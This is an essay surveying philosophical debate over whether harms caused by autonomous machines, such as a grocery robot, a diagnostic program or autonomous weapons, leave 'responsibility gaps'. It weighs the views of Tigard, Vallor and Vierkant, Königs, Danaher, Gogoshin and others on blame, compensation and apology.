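Nobody was careless when the grocery robot broke the old man's hip. People who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about whether it leaves a responsibility gap or was just an accident, and about whether a gap would be bad. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts philosophers into those who doubt that machines create responsibility gaps, those who think they do but that we needn't worry much, and those who think they do and that we should worry.

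### Flexible practices

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that the gap is real. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of his argument as follows. If we can trace a harm to someone who is fit to be held responsible, we should hold that person responsible, and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target either, the demand for someone to blame is unfounded, so failing to meet it leaves no gap.

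This is a good answer to someone who wants to blame a person for a storm. But people who believe in gaps already accept that nobody is fit to be blamed. They think the demand is reasonable anyway, at least in cases like Sparrow's massacre, and Tigard needs a further reason to think they are wrong.

Tigard also argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover machines. If a dog bites a neighbour, we hold the owner to account, although the owner couldn't have predicted that bite. We also demand answers from people who can't explain themselves. A manager who prefers applicants like himself may not know he is doing so, but we still ask him for his reasons and expect him to do better. Tigard thinks we can make similar demands of AI systems, while accepting that machines can't answer for themselves as moral agents.

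In the grocery robot's case, the supermarket could explain the accident and the developer could change the software to prevent another. Someone who thinks the gap concerns blame could accept all of this and still say the gap exists.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, agree with Tigard that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, but object that he doesn't explain what justifies them. The fact that we keep demanding answers from people doesn't show that we should. Vallor and Vierkant justify these practices by arguing that they make people more responsible over time. For example, a nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose has to face the patient's anger, feels terrible, and checks the labels more carefully afterwards.

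This works because the patient's anger can hurt her. Software has no feelings to hurt, and the people who build it often work in organisations that keep them away from anyone it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this problem a *vulnerability gap*. The gap is more worrying in the engineers' case than in the software's, because engineers can correct a program without making it feel bad, but an engineer who never hears about the old man has less reason to think about the next person.

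Vallor and Vierkant also deny that a lack of knowledge and control sets machines apart. They cite psychological research suggesting that people often don't know why they do things, though they note that some of the findings are disputed. But people can know what they are doing without knowing why. A driver who can't say why he chose the coast road still knows that he is driving and that cars can kill people.

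### Being responsible and being held responsible

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think much of the disagreement comes from an older dispute about what makes someone responsible. On one view, certain facts about a person, such as how much control she had, make her responsible, and our resentment is at best evidence of those facts. On the other, which they trace to Strawson, our practices of holding people responsible come first, and someone is responsible because she is a fitting target of those practices.

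We can compare the two views using the case of the woman whom the hospital's program wrongly diagnosed with lung cancer. Suppose the hospital and the program's designers took every reasonable precaution, but nearly everyone who hears about the case still resents the hospital.

If being responsible comes before being held responsible, then someone at the hospital is responsible only if they had enough control and knowledge, however many people are angry. If nobody did, and it still strongly seems that someone should be responsible, there is a gap.

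If being responsible depends on how people hold one another responsible, then whether there is a gap depends on what people do. Perhaps they have come to treat hospitals as responsible for whatever their programs tell patients, and hospitals accept this by apologising and changing the programs. If so, the hospitals are responsible and there is no gap.

The second view seems to let a majority decide who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon imagine most people starting to hold young children morally responsible. The children still wouldn't be responsible, so defenders of the view add that a response like resentment has to be *fitting*, meaning there is a suitable reason for it.

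This makes the two views harder to tell apart. Our present practice includes excuses such as "they couldn't have known", which Strawson used to explain why resentment fades. If those excuses apply to the hospital, resenting it isn't fitting, and it isn't blameworthy on either view. If our practices come first, people could close a gap by changing them, but that doesn't show that they have already done so.

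Oimann and Tollon looked for signs of each view in the work of seven authors, including the philosophers Heather Roff, Steven Kraaijeveld and Mark Coeckelbergh:

| | Believes in a gap | Doubts that there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible comes first | Nobody | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

The table helps to explain why Sparrow and Tigard seem not to address each other's arguments. Proof that an officer lacked control would settle the matter for Sparrow, but Tigard could reply that we have other ways of holding people responsible. The dispute about priority can't explain every disagreement, though, since Sparrow and Himmelreich are in the same row and disagree about whether the officer has enough control. Danaher's placement is odd because Oimann and Tollon classify him by his article on the retribution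 gap, but in 2022 he argued that we should welcome some responsibility gaps, which would make little sense if there weren't any.

### When a gap could arise

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) is open to the idea that responsibility gaps exist but asks when they occur. An engineer who deploys an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is obviously to blame if it injures bystanders, so a gap could arise only if everyone involved took proper care.

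But people who take proper care with ordinary machines aren't to blame for accidents either. Königs asks what conduct would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm, but blameless if an autonomous machine did.

A defender of responsibility gaps could compare the machine with a person. A pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would be guilty, so some blame disappears when an autonomous aircraft replaces him. This is Himmelreich's test, and Königs objects that the answer depends on which pilot we imagine. A pilot who bombed the soldiers out of spite would be guilty, but one whose instruments showed an attacking column might not be. The objection is convincing for machines that make mistakes, but less convincing for Sparrow's aircraft, which had detected that the soldiers were surrendering.

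In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva replies that Königs defines gaps too narrowly by requiring that nobody is responsible at all. On Da Silva's definition, there could be a gap when several slightly careless people build a diagnostic program in a garage, if the group isn't organised enough to be responsible in the way a company might be. Da Silva adds that there could be a gap in explanations even if there were none in blame.

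Königs sets aside harms that many people contribute to, so he and Da Silva are partly discussing different cases. The garage example shows that a gap can exist even when people have been careless. But the same people could have built an ordinary heart monitor just as badly, so the example doesn't show what the machine's autonomy adds.

### What is lost when nobody is to blame

Königs then assumes that gaps do exist and asks why we should worry about them.

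The most obvious worry is that gaps weaken deterrence, because developers may stop being careful if nobody can justly blame them, punish them or make them pay. Königs answers that careless developers would still deserve all of this, because gaps exist only when people have taken care. A supermarket manager who skips the safety tests, for example, could still be blamed.

He is right about what people deserve, but deterrence depends on what they expect to happen to them. If a robot's software is so opaque that a court can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, a careless developer may expect to avoid any penalty. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep test records, whether or not philosophers agree about responsibility gaps.

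Another worry is that victims won't get justice. Königs distinguishes being to blame for a harm from owing compensation for it, and doubts that the second requires the first. He is also sceptical of retribution, so he doesn't think victims lose anything they were entitled to if nobody suffers for what happened. His reply doesn't address the apology and the explanation that a victim may want.

Da Silva's proposal is more useful here. He thinks someone should fill a gap, roughly by doing what a responsible person would have done, if these conditions hold:

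- The harm is more than trivial, and something can be done about it.
- The gap was unavoidable, or there were good reasons to allow it.
- Filling it would achieve something that we want from responsibility, such as compensation or an apology.
- There is a particular person whom we have reason to ask.
- There is no other way to achieve the same thing.

If a public fund already compensates patients for wrong diagnoses, the woman can be compensated without anyone taking responsibility. But a fund can't apologise to her, so there is a reason to ask the hospital's director to do so. Da Silva also lists blame among the things we want from responsibility, but an innocent director doesn't become blameworthy by volunteering to take responsibility.

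A third worry is that people will lose trust in institutions. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss", and Oimann and Tollon think that democracies need to assign responsibility fairly to keep the public's trust. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a self-driving car that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. They argue that fining the company without blaming anyone in particular would neither satisfy the victims nor restore trust.

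That is very plausible, but hardly anyone would believe that the company had tested such a car properly. The example mainly shows that we should blame careless people, which Königs accepts. A better test would be a case where a car kills someone although the company took every reasonable precaution, and the company then publishes a full explanation. People might trust such cars less because there was nobody to blame, or they might care more about whether the cars were safer than human drivers. Researchers could investigate this, and the answer may differ between cars and weapons.

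The last worry is about respect for the people harmed, especially in war. The usual rules for fighting justly require armies to attack only military targets, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and use the least harmful means available. Königs points out that an autonomous weapon could follow all three rules even if nobody were responsible for what it did. Sparrow's requirement that someone be responsible is therefore a fourth rule, and it has to rest on his argument about respect for the enemy.

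Königs replies that saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect. Armies could also express respect in other ways, for example with monuments or a minute's silence. If autonomous weapons would save lives and people see them as disrespectful only because of a convention, we should try to change the convention.

The point about saving lives is strong if the weapons do save lives. The point about monuments is weaker. If an army kills a woman's son and won't tell her why, she may find its monument insulting. Respecting her means treating her as someone entitled to ask questions, which is more than symbolic. But she could get answers from the officer who sent the weapon, even if the officer had done nothing wrong.

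### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are good. His argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which someone must sacrifice one moral obligation or value for another and even the best decision leaves something to regret.

Danaher's main example is a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. She may have good reasons to save the younger patient and still feel that she has failed the older one. Danaher follows Bernard Williams in comparing this with a conflict between desires. If you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and you choose Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Conflicting beliefs are different, because a man who thinks he got married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday gives up the first belief.

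Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices, each of which has a cost:

- The doctor can persuade herself that the choice wasn't tragic. This is comforting, but it isn't true, and she may not be able to keep believing it.
- She can let someone else choose, which may only move the distress to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to.
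- She can choose for herself and accept responsibility. This is honest, but she may feel terrible guilt, and others may blame her unfairly for a decision that had no right answer.

A machine could make the choice without feeling distress. But the doctor would benefit only if nobody held her responsible for what the machine chose, so Danaher thinks we should accept the gap.

He restricts the argument to tragic choices, and to cases where we are confident that the machine is reliable and takes the conflicting values into account. He warns that people who delegate too often may get worse at making moral decisions. The argument also wouldn't apply to a machine that could suffer as the doctor does.

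Di Nucci's view of delegation is an obvious objection, since it leaves the doctor responsible for whatever the machine chooses. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who disagree about how to share a field and ask an arbitrator to decide. They are responsible for going to the arbitrator, but they went so that the decision would no longer be theirs. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegated it.

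This last reply weakens his case for gaps. If the doctor wouldn't have deserved blame for choosing the younger patient, the machine hasn't removed any deserved blame. By Himmelreich's test, there isn't a gap, because a human who made the same choice wouldn't have been responsible either. The machine may spare her guilt and unfair criticism, which is a benefit, but we could also spare her some of the criticism by not blaming doctors for impossible decisions.

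A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide how the machine will choose. A doctor can weigh age against other factors without saying exactly how much each counts. The developers of a program for allocating ventilators may have to give each factor a numerical weight, which makes the tragic choice harder to ignore. Danaher discusses a similar problem with software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. No program can meet every reasonable standard of fairness, so someone has to choose among them.

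Danaher concedes part of this objection, but says that developers could build a system that doesn't reveal how it weighs the factors, and that this might sometimes be better. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that we be confident the machine takes the conflicting values into account. A hospital can't be very confident of this if it doesn't know whether the program gives any weight to the 80-year-old's life. The patient's daughter would also have no way to find out why he didn't get the ventilator.

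Companies could also abuse the argument by calling an ordinary business decision tragic and handing it to a machine. Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. This safeguard is sensible, but it means that some people will be able to explain the decision to delegate, so the remaining gap would be narrower than the one he set out to defend.

### If ordinary blame is already doubtful

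Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, asks whether ordinary blame is worth protecting. Some philosophers deny that anyone ever deserves blame in the *basic* sense, which means deserving it just for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. If they are right, even a murderer doesn't deserve blame in this sense, and machines couldn't create a new gap because it would already exist for all human wrongdoing.

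Gogoshin relies more on evidence that blame often works badly, and doesn't assume that the sceptics are right. Blame can make it harder for people with addictions to change their behaviour, for example, and can teach people to avoid blame instead of harm. A driver may keep to the speed limit only because she fears a fine, without coming to care more about pedestrians.

Two of Gogoshin's examples come from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to punish or fire workers who made mistakes on its assembly line, so workers hid small problems until they grew into big ones. The company later began treating reports of problems as useful and looking for deeper causes, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. According to Waller, errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

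These examples are encouraging, but Toyota also started making better use of its workers' knowledge, so we can't credit the whole improvement to ending blame. Toyota also had a strong incentive to fix its mistakes, because its own customers were driving the faulty cars. A company whose robots injure passers-by may have a weaker incentive. And it is hard to believe that air traffic control could work without any penalty for a controller who turned up drunk.

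Gogoshin thinks that responsibility has two main purposes, to encourage good behaviour and to repair harm, and that neither depends on basic desert. As an alternative, Gogoshin proposes that people with a legitimate stake in a machine should agree to its use beforehand, knowing what it does and how often it fails. Their agreement should depend on how necessary the machine is and whether it serves the public. They can then treat its failures as problems to solve together. Gogoshin borrows Waller's term "take-charge responsibility" for responsibility like a captain's for a ship, which doesn't imply that the captain deserves blame if the ship sinks.

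A critic could accept all this and reply that a society without blame still needs someone to answer for harm and repair it. Gogoshin agrees that harm needs repair but wants the group to share responsibility, and people easily neglect shared jobs. If the residents, the supermarket and the developer had all approved the grocery robots, each might assume another was looking after the old man.

Waller's comparison suggests a solution, since a ship normally has one captain. The group could name one person in advance to explain any accident, arrange help for the victim and get the robots fixed. But if the old man wrote to this person three times and she never answered, he could hardly complain without blaming her.
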